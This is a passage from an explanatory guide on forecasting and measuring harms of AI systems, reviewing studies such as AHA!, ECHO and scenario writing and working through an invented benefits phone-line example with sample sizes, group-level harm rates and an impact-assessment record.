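Broccia and colleagues first tried the method on an invented hiring process. Software extracts information from CVs, an AI model ranks the candidates, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. Three analysts found eight hazards, including software that misses information in unusual CVs and recruiters who rely too much on the ranking. Hazards like these can combine. If the software misses a qualification because of a CV's layout, the candidate gets a lower rank, and a recruiter who trusts the ranking never opens the CV to see the mistake.

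To decide which hazards to deal with first, the team rates each one's impact, from low to critical, and its likelihood, from rare to systemic. Broccia and colleagues combine the two ratings into a level of risk:

| Risk | Hazards at this level |
|---|---|
| Low | Low impact if rare or possible; moderate impact if rare |
| Medium | Low impact if likely or systemic; moderate impact if possible; high or critical impact if rare |
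| Medium-high | Moderate impact if likely; high impact if possible |
| High | Moderate impact if systemic; high impact if likely; critical impact if possible or likely |
| Critical | High or critical impact if systemic |

A hazard is "systemic" if the rules or structure of the process produce it, so it will recur until someone changes them. The team also records differences in treatment that it considers justified, and gives them an impact of "none", so that others can question them.

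A rare hazard that could break the law gets the same "medium" label as a minor one that occurs regularly. The ratings are also subjective, as academics in two focus groups pointed out, and Broccia and colleagues did not test how reliable they were. A team should therefore read a hazard's description before deciding to deal with it later.

The researchers then analysed two real hiring processes, at an international machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a university school in Switzerland with about 150. Managers responsible for human resources described each process in a two-hour session and corrected the researchers' account of it. Two researchers separately marked hazards on a printed diagram, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

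They found hazards in up to 27% of the parts of a process. Some of these hazards would exist without software, such as internal routes to a job that outsiders never hear about, or recruiters' familiarity with a candidate's background. The managers confirmed that the hazards were relevant and thought most of the proposed changes were appropriate, though they expected local conditions to hinder some of them. Independent review and collective decisions looked useful for other organisations too.

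The case studies are good evidence that outside analysts can find hazards that the people in charge recognise. They are weaker evidence that a busy team could find them alone, because researchers did the analysis and one of them had led the development of the method. Only three managers and no applicants judged the results. A manager can say whether a hazard seems realistic, but may not know why good candidates give up halfway through an application.

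### Forecasts by a language model

AHA!, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", uses a language model to help fill in an ethical matrix. Buçinca and colleagues tried it on five hypothetical tools. One would scan employees' emails for toxic language and notify the manager of anyone who used it. For this tool, the method works as follows:

1. **Scenario.** The team describes the tool and its use in a sentence or two.
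2. **Stakeholders.** GPT-3 suggests who might be affected, after seeing an example list that the researchers wrote for a hiring tool. The researchers then refine its suggestions. The email scanner had 12 groups, including senders, receivers, their families and the tool's developers.
3. **Problem behaviours.** The team chooses what could go wrong. The researchers used false alarms and missed cases, and varied whether the mistake happened once or repeatedly, whether it was severe, and whether the story named a type of harm. This made 16 combinations.
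4. **Short stories.** For each stakeholder and behaviour, software writes an unfinished story. It asks readers to imagine that they are, say, the employee who receives the emails, and to complete a sentence ending "you may be harmed because".
5. **Harms.** Three paid crowd workers complete each story, and GPT-3 completes it three times. People can then group the answers by type of harm.

The scenario has to include what the organisation will do with the output. In early trials where this was unclear, both the crowd workers and GPT-3 described ways to misuse the tool instead of harms it could cause. The researchers therefore specified that the scanner would notify the employee's manager.

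The five scenarios produced 4,113 answers. Only 7% made no sense or described no harm, and 63% of these came from the crowd workers. Asking about both false alarms and missed cases proved useful. For the email scanner and a filter for social media posts, false alarms produced more answers about losses such as a job or an account, while missed cases produced more about stereotypes and exposure to abuse. Making the mistakes severe or repeated made no significant difference, perhaps because the stories barely conveyed the severity or repetition. In one story, the only sign of repetition was the change from "a post" to "posts".

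Buçinca and colleagues also counted the different kinds of harm that each source suggested per stakeholder. These are the averages for three of the scenarios:

| Scenario | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email scanning | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Content moderation | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |

For content moderation, about eight kinds of harm came from both the crowd workers and GPT-3 (13.9 from crowd workers + 12.9 from GPT-3 − 18.5 combined). Five or six came only from the crowd workers, and four or five only from GPT-3. Across all the scenarios, GPT-3's output covered poor service, lost opportunities and well-being more, while the crowd workers wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning treatment.

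The researchers conclude that people and the model together cover more than either does alone. But some of the gain may come from quantity, since the combined set had six answers to each story and each separate set had only three. Six answers from GPT-3 alone would probably have covered more than three did. A fairer test would compare six answers from one source with a combined set of three from each.

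They also interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, seven from a large technology company and two from universities. Each specialist brainstormed harms for a scenario and then looked through the harms from AHA!. All nine found sensible harms they thought they would have missed. One had not thought of content moderators, despite knowing how stressful their work is. Another said it was very easy to forget the other applicants for a job.

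The specialists disagreed about when to use such a tool. Some thought it would give untrained teams a place to start. Others wanted teams to think for themselves first, because a team with a ready-made list may only copy from it. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using AHA! mainly as a second check.

Several interviewees worried that the method replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them. Each scenario produced about 820 answers. At half a minute per answer, reading them all would take almost seven hours, and the team would still have to decide what to do. Software could group similar answers, but ranking them by severity is harder to automate. One specialist objected to severity scores and asked whose values they would reflect.

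Another imagined taking 700 possible legal problems to an executive and getting a bigger budget. That might work, but it would work equally well if most of the problems were far-fetched, so someone should first pick out the plausible ones.

AHA! covers only a tool's mistakes, as its designers acknowledge. For the benefits line, it would fill in the matrix's first two columns but leave the last one empty.

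### Models' forecasts and the news

A list of sensible harms can still leave out important ones. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, looked for such gaps by comparing models' forecasts with news reports. They collected 17,590 articles, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that mentioned negative impacts of AI. They used GPT-3.5 to extract a description of each technology and the impacts mentioned.

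The researchers then gave four other models 514 of the descriptions and asked for one negative impact each time. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct worked from an ordinary prompt. GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, a small open model, had extra training on impacts from the news collection. The table shows how often some types of impact came up, leaving out GPT-3:

| Type of impact | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B with extra training |
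|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society, such as disinformation | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| The economy, such as lost jobs | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 13.9% |
| Governance, such as a lack of accountability | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Trouble detecting AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The two models without extra training wrote about the economy far more often than the news did, and hardly ever about governance. A team that relied on one of them for the benefits line might get many forecasts of job losses and none about callers who can't find anyone to explain a decision.

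These gaps may be smaller than they look, because the researchers asked for only one impact per technology, and a model that always gave the most obvious answer would never give the others. It is also unsurprising that a model trained on news impacts produces a similar mix.

The quality ratings did little to separate good forecasts from bad ones. The researchers judged none of the 1,934 negative impacts forecast by the models implausible, and they rated "mind control" through a brain implant as somewhat plausible. They also thought 79% of GPT-4's impacts needed more explanation, though the prompt had limited it to one sentence.

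GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old, so their strengths and gaps are not a reliable guide to those of a 2026 model. A newer model can probably give a fuller account of how a harm would happen, but a team should test the one it plans to use. With web search turned off, the team can give the model descriptions of several tools whose harms came to light after its training data ends, leave out what happened, and count how many of the documented harms the model lists. Older cases are unsuitable because the training data may include reports of what happened. For example, a model may list mistranslated greetings as a risk only because it was trained on reports of the Palestinian construction worker's arrest.

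### Asking members of the public

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) collected forecasts from people and a language model using stories like those in AHA!. The columns of its table list causes of unfairness that arise while developers build, test and deploy a system, such as training data that leaves some people out or test data that doesn't resemble the people the system will serve. If a cell contains a serious harm, the team knows which part of its work to check.

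The researchers recruited 251 students, mostly in science and technology, from two European universities. After an hour's lecture on AI bias and harm, each read two stories about a system for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. They chose up to two harms from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, with an extra question about harm to social groups in the stories about patients and applicants. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions. These were the most common answers for two of the five causes in hiring:

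| | Training data leaves people out | Test data doesn't resemble applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Lost opportunity (58%) | Lost opportunity (72%) |
| Applicant's social group | Stereotyping (47%) | Forcing people into fixed categories (56%), demeaning them (50%) |
| Developer | Lost opportunity, alienation, damage to health or well-being (41% each) | Extra work (47%) |
| Company | Lost opportunity (68%) | Lost opportunity (61%) |

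The developer's row shows that a bad system can also harm those who build it. But the applicant and the company each have the same answer in both columns, so the table doesn't help a team decide which cause to deal with first. The study considered eight combinations of system and stakeholder and found strong evidence that the answers depended on the cause in only one, for social groups of patients. About 16 people judged each story, so one person's answer could change a percentage by about six points.

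The researchers did not choose the students for their experience of the roles they judged, and the students sometimes misread the options, for example by choosing "technology-facilitated violence" for stories that contained no violence. The list of harms was fixed, so nobody could suggest one the researchers hadn't thought of, and it left out harms to society as a whole. The researchers pooled ChatGPT-4's answers with the students', so the results don't show whether people and models forecast different harms.

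The public may also overlook what it can't see. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 American adults about an imaginary chatbot. Each participant read one of 24 situations, such as cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. About half read only what the user wanted to do and had to suggest what could go wrong. The others also read about a failure, such as a recipe that contained nuts.

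Among participants who had to suggest a failure, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned made-up information. Few mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data. People notice bad answers because they see them on the screen, but they can seldom tell from a chatbot's answer whose words were used to train it.

The harms people thought of depended more on the situation than on the type of failure. For example, a recipe with nuts and a wrong trivia answer were both failures of common sense, but participants associated the recipe with injury and the trivia answer with false beliefs and a loss of trust. A team that wants useful forecasts should therefore describe a particular situation to people rather than ask what they think of AI in general.

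About 93% of the participants already used generative AI, a much higher share than among Americans generally. The few who didn't were more likely to bring up data collection, and one described the technology as built on theft and plagiarism. Most of the situations asked people to imagine themselves as the chatbot's user, which may be why so few thought of users who mean harm. Someone assessing an email assistant could ask half the participants to imagine sending messages with it, and the other half to imagine that a friend's assistant is reading the messages they send.

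### Scenario writing

In scenario writing, people describe possible harms in their own words. *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024) suggests including developers, professional users and ordinary people, especially from marginalised groups. The organisers explain what the technology can and can't do and how it is developing. Each participant then writes a short story about its future effects. Afterwards, participants can explain the values behind their story and suggest ways to prevent the harm, or judge whether a proposed rule would prevent it. Researchers group the harms in the stories and may count them, but keep quotations to preserve the circumstances.

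For example, a woman who uses the benefits line might write that her partner makes her put calls on speakerphone. She has secretly arranged to move out, and when she calls about her claim, the line correctly reads out her new address and he hears it. An engineer testing whether the line reads addresses accurately would count this call as a success. The story also suggests a remedy in confirming addresses without saying them aloud.

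Perhaps only one story in 200 would describe this danger, while 60 would be complaints about long menus. The counts show what participants thought of most often, so the team also has to read the rare stories to look for serious harms.

The instructions can influence the results. If the organisers' introduction is mostly about wrong answers, the stories probably will be too. Scenario writing can also be expensive and slow to analyse. Paying 200 people $15 an hour for 45 minutes each would cost $2,250. If a researcher then spent 20 minutes on each story, the analysis would take about 67 hours.

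### The case for participation and its critics

One argument for involving affected people is that they know things the team doesn't. Kieslich and colleagues point out that experts can miss effects outside their own experience, while people who live with a system encounter its harms regularly. A second argument is that whoever carries out an assessment has the power to decide which harms to examine and whose interests come first. A company may concentrate on the risks that are cheapest for it to address, and outsiders can object only if they are involved or can read the results.

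Critics reply that participants are often unpaid, consulted too late or given no power to change the tool. Suppose the benefits office invites callers to a workshop two weeks before the line opens, when it has already signed the contract and announced the closure of its front desk. The callers ask it to keep the desk open, but the office goes ahead with its plan. They have given up an afternoon without changing anything, and the office can now tell the city council that it consulted them. This could be worse than holding no workshop, because the council may ask fewer questions.

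The criticism is strongest when an organisation presents a workshop as shared decision-making. A team can still learn from people who have no vote, as long as it pays them and tells them beforehand what could change. It should decide whether it wants information, advice or joint control, and say so in the invitation. If it asks only for information, it can't later claim that the participants approved the tool.

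Timing matters for all three purposes. Tantalaki and colleagues warn that a project has less room for fundamental changes as it commits its resources. The benefits office could consult callers before it writes the tender, when adding a human alternative might take one more sentence in the requirements. After the office signs the contract, the same change could mean renegotiating it.

Fees for taking part may count as income for people on benefits, so the office should check the rules first and offer another form of compensation if necessary. Callers may also be afraid to criticise an organisation that controls their money, so an independent advice charity could run the sessions and pass on the comments without names.

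Even a fair process will leave people out. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that some marginalised groups may be unable or unwilling to take part. Those who attend can't speak for everyone else and may disagree among themselves. Someone who hates phone menus may want a person to answer every call, while someone who stammers may prefer software that doesn't hurry him. The team can record both views without claiming that the workshop settled the disagreement.

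### Combining the forecasts

None of these studies gave the same tool to a team, a current language model and the people affected, so any comparison is indirect. Mapping a process seems best for finding harms that arise when work passes from one person or program to another. Language models quickly list possible harms to groups that a team has forgotten, but may favour familiar subjects. Affected people know about circumstances like the call on speakerphone, but they may know nothing about the training data unless someone tells them.

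It makes sense to collect the forecasts separately, so that no one's list narrows the others' thinking. The people affected can describe their experiences while the team maps the process. The team can then ask a model which harms both have missed.

Separate lists also give a rough estimate of how many harms both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. If one group lists *a* harms, another lists *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the same method estimates the total as *a* × *b* / *m*. Suppose the team lists 20 harms and the callers list 15, with five in common. Together they have found 30, but the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60, so about half may be missing.

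The estimate assumes that the two groups worked independently and that every harm was equally easy to think of. It will be too low if both lists contain mostly obvious harms, and too high if each group sees harms the other can't. So the team shouldn't treat 60 as a target, but such a small overlap is a good reason to ask a third group.

### Whether the forecasts come true

None of these studies followed a tool once it was in use to see which forecasts came true. AHA! and ECHO used hypothetical systems, the managers in the hiring case studies judged whether hazards seemed realistic, and the news articles mixed feared harms with real ones. The studies therefore show that people find many of the forecasts sensible, but not whether the forecasts are accurate.

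A proper check would measure both the share of forecasts that came true and the share of actual harms that were forecast. Suppose a team forecasts 40 harms for the benefits line, and after a year six of them have happened, along with four that nobody forecast. The first figure is 15% (6 out of 40) and the second is 60% (6 out of 10). The second matters more for a team trying to protect people, since an unnecessary forecast may only waste some time.

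Even these figures could be misleading, because a good forecast may prevent the harm. If the office stops the line from reading out addresses, the woman's partner won't hear hers, and the forecast will look like a false alarm. The team should note what it changed because of each forecast, and count separately the forecasts it acted on. It also can't rely on complaints to find out which harms happened.

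### Signs of a poor exercise

A reviewer can often recognise a poor exercise from the entries in the matrix:

| Weak entry | What is wrong | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| "The system may be biased" | It is generic and would fit almost any tool | The line misunderstands the local dialect, so callers give up and lose a payment |
| "Callers may get wrong answers", with no other group in the matrix | It covers only users | A wrong summary places a caller's former husband at her address, and the office investigates him |
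| "People may lose trust" | It gives no mechanism | After two wrong answers a caller stops ringing, so she doesn't report a change in her income and later has to repay money |

A quick way to spot a generic entry is to replace the tool's name with that of a completely different tool. If "the system may be biased" makes as much sense for a spelling checker as for a benefits line, whoever wrote it hasn't thought much about the benefits line. When an entry leaves out how the harm would happen, the team can't tell what to test or where to intervene.

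Other warning signs appear only when a reviewer looks at the matrix as a whole:

- Every harm comes from an error, and none from the tool working as intended.
- All the cells in a row contain nearly the same words.
- The remedies are all cheap, such as a notice or a training video.
- The team can't name anything that it changed, tested or decided against because of the exercise.

A short matrix can still be good. Ten specific entries that lead to two design changes are more useful than 800 that nobody has read.

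## Measuring whether a forecast harm is real

A forecast such as "the phone line misunderstands the local dialect, so callers give up and lose a payment" describes a chain of events, and a team can test it by counting how often each event happens. The team can't test every forecast, so it has to choose which ones to test. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, suggest considering how common a harm is, how severe it is and how unevenly it falls on different groups. Before testing, the team can only guess how common a harm is, so a harm that could stop someone's income deserves a test even if the team expects it to be rare.

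### From a forecast to a test

Truong and colleagues divide measurement into four steps, which would work like this for the benefits line:

1. **Say what to measure.** The statement names an amount, a concept, the cases to examine and the population. Here it is the percentage of valid claims that people lose after a failed call, among everyone who rings about a claim in one month.
2. **Define the terms.** A call fails if the caller neither gets what she rang for nor reaches a member of staff. A claim is lost if the office stops or refuses a payment to someone entitled to it.
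3. **Decide how to score each case.** Two people listen to each sampled call separately, and a third checks the claim four weeks later.
4. **Apply the procedure** to real calls.

The definitions should also state which differences between people justify different results. On Truong and colleagues' account of fairness, people who are alike in those respects should face the same chance of harm, whatever group they belong to. Entitlement to a benefit justifies paying one caller and not another, but dialect and distance from an office don't. The team should therefore compare callers who are entitled to the payment.

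It also helps to decide beforehand what result would be unacceptable. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 computing papers, and only 26.9% came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The right threshold depends on the use. Truong and colleagues suggest that a chatbot producing offensive text 1% of the time might be acceptable as a general assistant but not in mental health support.

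### Results for each group

The numbers in this example are invented. In one month the line takes 8,000 calls from group A, who speak the standard variety, and 2,000 from group B, who speak the local dialect. Each call comes from a different person with a valid claim. The line fails on 5% of A's calls and 15% of B's. Of the callers it fails, half of those in A lose their claim, as do 80% of those in B, who live further from an office and find it harder to sort out the problem in person.

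| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Failed calls | 400 (5%) | 300 (15%) | 700 (7%) |
| Lost claims | 200 (2.5%) | 240 (12%) | 440 (4.4%) |

The overall failure rate of 7% is close to group A's because group A makes most of the calls. A manager who saw only this figure wouldn't know that calls from dialect speakers (group B) fail three times as often as other calls. The failure rates for each group still understate the difference in harm. Once a call has failed, group B's callers are 1.6 times as likely to lose a claim, which makes them 4.8 times as likely to lose one overall (3 × 1.6).

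Suppose the supplier improves the speech recogniser until it fails on only 5% of B's calls, the same rate as for A. Group B then has 100 failed calls and loses 80 claims, so 4% of its callers lose a claim, compared with 2.5% of A's. Model error can't explain this remaining gap, which comes from what callers can do after a failure.

The office could instead open another route to a human, by having staff ring back everyone whose call fails. Suppose that only 10% of failed callers in either group then lose their claim:

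| Change | Claims lost in group A | Claims lost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 (2.5%) | 240 (12%) |
| Better recogniser for group B | 200 (2.5%) | 80 (4%) |
| Staff ring back | 40 (0.5%) | 30 (1.5%) |
| Both changes | 40 (0.5%) | 10 (0.5%) |

Ringing back saves more claims than the better recogniser, even though the line still fails on 15% of B's calls. This assumes that 10% of failed callers still lose their claim after ringing back is introduced. For group B, ringing back remains the better choice only if that share is below about 27% (80 / 300). The share could be higher if the software doesn't notice some failures, or if callers share a phone and miss the return call. At ten minutes each, 700 return calls also take about 117 hours of staff time a month, which the better recogniser would reduce to about 83.

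In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) use a similar chain of multiplication to estimate what a model's failures might cost. On one benchmark, a standard set of scored test cases, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time when testers tried to trick it into breaching copyright. Yu and colleagues assume that 1% of a medium-sized service's 3.6 million yearly queries are such attempts, which gives about 216 failures a year. If 0.2% of those failures lead to a legal claim costing about $31,600, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year.

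They offer this only as an order of magnitude. Their 1% includes attempts to trick a model about any subject, so the figure for copyright is probably lower. The chain also ends with the company's costs. To measure harm to authors, it would have to end with what authors lose, just as the chain for the benefits line ends with lost claims rather than the office's legal bills.

### How many calls to check

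A difference between two small samples may be due to chance. If the team checks the same number of calls, n, from each group, a standard formula gives the number it needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates that the team wants to tell apart. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the groups had equal failure rates, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

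For rates of 5% and 15%, n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01, or about 140 calls per group. For 5% and 8%, n is about 1,060. A team that checked only 140 calls per group would have roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting the smaller gap, so it could conclude very little from finding no significant difference. The team also has to sample each group separately, because 280 calls picked at random from all 10,000 would include only about 56 from group B.

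Testing each link in the chain can require fewer people than testing the final harm. The team would need about 2,190 callers per group to tell a 2.5% rate of lost claims from a 4% rate, which is more than group B's total for the month. But it needs only about 36 per group to tell 50% from 80% among people whose calls failed. The formula is less exact for such small samples, so following up 50 per group would be safer. The people who are hardest to reach may also be the most likely to have lost a claim, so the team should look up their claims in the office's records as well as phoning them.

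Each group's result should come with a confidence interval. If 21 of 140 sampled calls from group B fail, the failure rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 22%. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure with no interval.

### Whether the score measures the harm

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what people say it measures. Suppose the supplier reports the percentage of "completed calls" and counts every call that ends without a transfer to staff as completed. A caller who gives up then counts as a success, so the score can rise as the line gets worse. The score is reliable if two listeners agree on which calls ended without a transfer, but it still doesn't measure whether callers got help.

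The team can check by phoning a random sample of these callers and asking whether they got what they needed. It should sample each group separately, because a score can be more misleading for one group than for another. If 95% of A's "completed" callers got help and only 70% of B's did, the supplier's score will understate the gap between them.

Scores can also lose their validity when people reuse a benchmark for a broader purpose. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, give the example of Winogender and WinoBias. Researchers designed these benchmarks for the narrow problem of working out whom a pronoun refers to, and the results show whether a model links occupations with gender. Developers now commonly use them to assess social bias in general. Of the 95 evaluations of representational harm and toxicity that Rauh and colleagues found,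 23% measured links between occupations and two genders. A model could do well on all of those and still demean disabled or older people.

Even tests with the same stated purpose may measure different things. Truong and colleagues compared three measures of stereotyping. The first counts words that set a group apart from a supposed norm, the second compares how positive a model's sentences about different groups are, and the third scores the emotional associations of individual words. The measures have no common scale, and the second would count patronising praise in a group's favour.

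The best protection is to start from the forecast and ask what someone would observe if the harm happened:

| Forecast harm | Convenient measure | Closer measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers lose payments | Word error rate | Valid claims lost per 1,000 callers in each group |
| The office investigates a caller's former husband because of a wrong summary | Average accuracy of summaries | False statements about third persons, and the investigations that follow |
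| Staff get poor reviews for correcting the line's mistakes | Number of calls per adviser | Time spent on corrections, and whether reviews allow for it |

Convenient measures such as word error rate are still useful for finding causes. If group B starts losing more claims, evaluators can use the word error rate to check whether the recogniser is responsible.

### Capability, human interaction and wider effects

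Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose evaluating a system at three layers. All of them worked at Google DeepMind. The layers differ in how much of the setting they take into account:

- **Capability** covers what the system and its parts do when tested alone. For the benefits line, this includes how often the recogniser drops the word "not".
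- **Human interaction** covers what happens to people who use the system or encounter its output, such as whether callers notice a wrong answer in time to correct it.
- **Systemic impact** covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. The office might send too few advisers to a district because the line completes fewer of its calls.

A good result at one layer doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. A capability test can show that a model produces false statements, but whether people believe them depends on who they are and how the product presents its answers. Whether public trust in the news falls also depends on factors such as fact-checking organisations. Evaluators can work on all three layers at the same time.

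Weidinger and colleagues' survey found few evaluations of human interaction or systemic impact, and so did Rauh and colleagues' review of more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023. Rismani and colleagues give the closest numerical breakdown, though they sorted measures by part of the system:

| What the measure examines | Share of 791 measures |
|---|---|
| The model | 57.3% |
| Its output | 42.6% |
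| Interaction between users and output | 25.4% |
| Data and other input | 16.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some measures examine several parts. The row for interaction between users and output roughly matches the human interaction layer, and the other rows belong to the capability layer. No row matches systemic impact. Rismani and colleagues linked 205 measures to harm to society, but all of these concerned either the environment or a loss of information, such as users not understanding how a system works. None covered cultural, economic or political harm. They also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced.

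Most of these papers date from 2023 or earlier, but newer work has a similar emphasis. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Studies with human participants also have gaps. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024) reviewed 21 of them and found that about half compared different groups of users, often only after the researchers had collected the data. By then, a study may have too few people from a group, such as dialect speakers, to make a useful comparison.

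Published research may not reflect how companies evaluate their systems, and a small survey suggests that many do less evaluation than researchers do. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI companies connected with one startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and three relied entirely on user feedback after release.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, explain why evaluators can't infer effects on people from a model's output alone. Finding manipulative language in a chatbot's answer doesn't show that it changed anyone's decision. They recommend writing down how the model's behaviour is suspected to affect a person, then measuring both the behaviour and the effect in an experiment. Once the experiment has confirmed the link, an automated test of the behaviour may be enough. For instance, if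 a pilot shows that callers who repeat themselves three times often lose their claims, the office handling the claims can monitor repetitions from then on.

### Running a pilot

A pilot can test the whole chain with real callers. The lost-claims calculation attributed every loss after a failed call to the failure, but some people would have missed their deadline anyway. To find out how many, the office can randomly assign callers to the line or to a member of staff, then compare lost claims in the two groups. The office should guarantee participants' payments during the pilot so that nobody goes without rent money, and it should record which claims would otherwise have been lost.

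The pilot's conditions need to match those after release. If the office runs the pilot while its front desk is open and then closes the desk, the pilot will underestimate the harm, because callers whose calls failed could still go to the desk. The software needs to match too. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output depends on how people reach it and whether it can search the web, so typing questions into the line's language model would be a poor substitute for calling the line.

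A short pilot will also miss slow effects, such as callers giving up on the line after several bad calls. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises scripted tests for removing variation in people's behaviour, which can hide gradual changes such as growing reliance on a system.

The pilot should also include people who never use the tool. *CIRCLE* (2026) suggests recruiting a larger share of people who don't use AI than a random sample would contain. The office could interview people in group B's district who have never called the line and ask how long they wait for an adviser. It would need the same figures from before the pilot to tell whether the line had changed the wait.

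### Complaints and incident reports

After release, the office can repeat its main measurements every month by linking call records to claims. Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor measure of how common a harm is. Suppose that one in ten lost claims in group A leads to a complaint, and one in 40 in group B. The 200 lost claims in group A then produce 20 complaints, and the 240 in group B produce six. Someone who counted only complaints would conclude that the line mainly harms group A, even though group B lost more claims.

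Incident reports have a similar weakness. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database record harms that people have observed, which makes them a good source of forecasts to test. But a harm gets into one only if someone notices it, connects it with an AI system and reports it. The reports also don't include how many times people used the system without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them.

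Harm to non-users is especially likely to go unrecorded. Software usually organises its logs by account or session, and a caller's former husband, for example, has neither. If the software's summary of the call wrongly places him at her address, the log still shows a successful call. The harm may happen weeks later in another department, where staff record it as a dispute over income. He may correct the mistake without learning that software made it, so even a careful complaints team would have no reason to connect his case with the phone line.

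The office can make such cases easier to find by linking each decision to the summary staff relied on. When someone overturns a decision, staff can check whether the line contributed to the mistake. An incident form can include questions about who else the event affected and whether anyone has told them. These steps depend on somebody challenging the decision, so the office also needs to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

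### Harms that resist measurement

Some harms are too rare to show up in a pilot. The woman whose partner hears her new address over the speakerphone may be one caller in 50,000, and waiting for a reliable rate would mean waiting for several women to be hurt. None of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected covered violence that technology makes easier. The office can act without a rate, because one test call can show that the line reads addresses aloud, and a women's refuge can explain why this is dangerous.

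Other harms are hard to quantify. A caller may object to a stranger hearing about her debts even if nothing else happens to her. A survey could count how many callers feel this way, but a low percentage wouldn't show that her objection was unreasonable. Interviews and legal analysis provide better evidence of such harms.

Critics therefore object that demanding numbers favours the harms that are easiest to count. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, and interviewed ten representatives of model developers. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention, which one interviewee attributed partly to its being easier to measure than other social impacts. Only about 8%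 of the release reports covered the labour of people who label data and moderate content.

Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain all the gaps in reporting, however. Developers used to report environmental impact fairly often, but such reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although energy use is no harder to measure now. An interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Dropping the demand for numbers wouldn't overcome this reluctance and could give companies another excuse not to report.

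Pass-or-fail rates can also mislead readers about severity. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on such rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. On a pass-or-fail test, a benefits line that mishears 100 questions about opening hours would score the same as one that cuts off 100 payments.

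It seems reasonable to ask a team for numbers where it can get them, and never to treat a missing number as zero. The people affected should have a say in what the team counts. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) notes that current practice gives affected communities few ways to influence this. Without their input, the benefits office might measure how long callers wait, while Group B's callers would probably ask it to measure how far they have to travel when the line fails.

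## Recording the assessment and deciding on release

Before a phone line opens, someone has to weigh the measurements, such as how many callers lose a claim, alongside the harms that nobody could measure. They then have to decide whether to open the line and leave a record that others can check. That record is the impact assessment, a written account of a system's expected effects. *Anticipating impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024) quotes Andrew Selbst's definition, in which the developer investigates potential harms before a system goes into use, documents the findings, and then publishes them or reports them to a regulator. A buyer such as the benefits office needs its own assessment, because the supplier doesn't know that the office plans to close its front desk.

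### What the record contains

For each serious harm, a reader should be able to get from the people affected to the decision without guessing. Here is one entry for the hypothetical benefits line, using the invented figures from its first measurements:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Callers who speak the local dialect lose valid claims after failed calls |
| Choice | Many have no alternative, since they lack internet access and live far from an office |
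| Evidence | 12% lost a claim in one month, against 2.5% of other callers |
| Measure | Staff ring back after every failed call |
| Remaining harm | About 1.5% would still lose a claim, against 0.5% of other callers |
| Decision | Open the line only if staff can ring back |
| When to stop | More than 2% of dialect speakers lose a claim in any month |
| Responsible | The head of the benefits office |

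The full document also describes the tool and its intended use, what the supplier's data statement shows, which groups the team left out, and which harms they couldn't measure. The "when to stop" row is easy to omit, but without it the office could explain away bad results month after month.

### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

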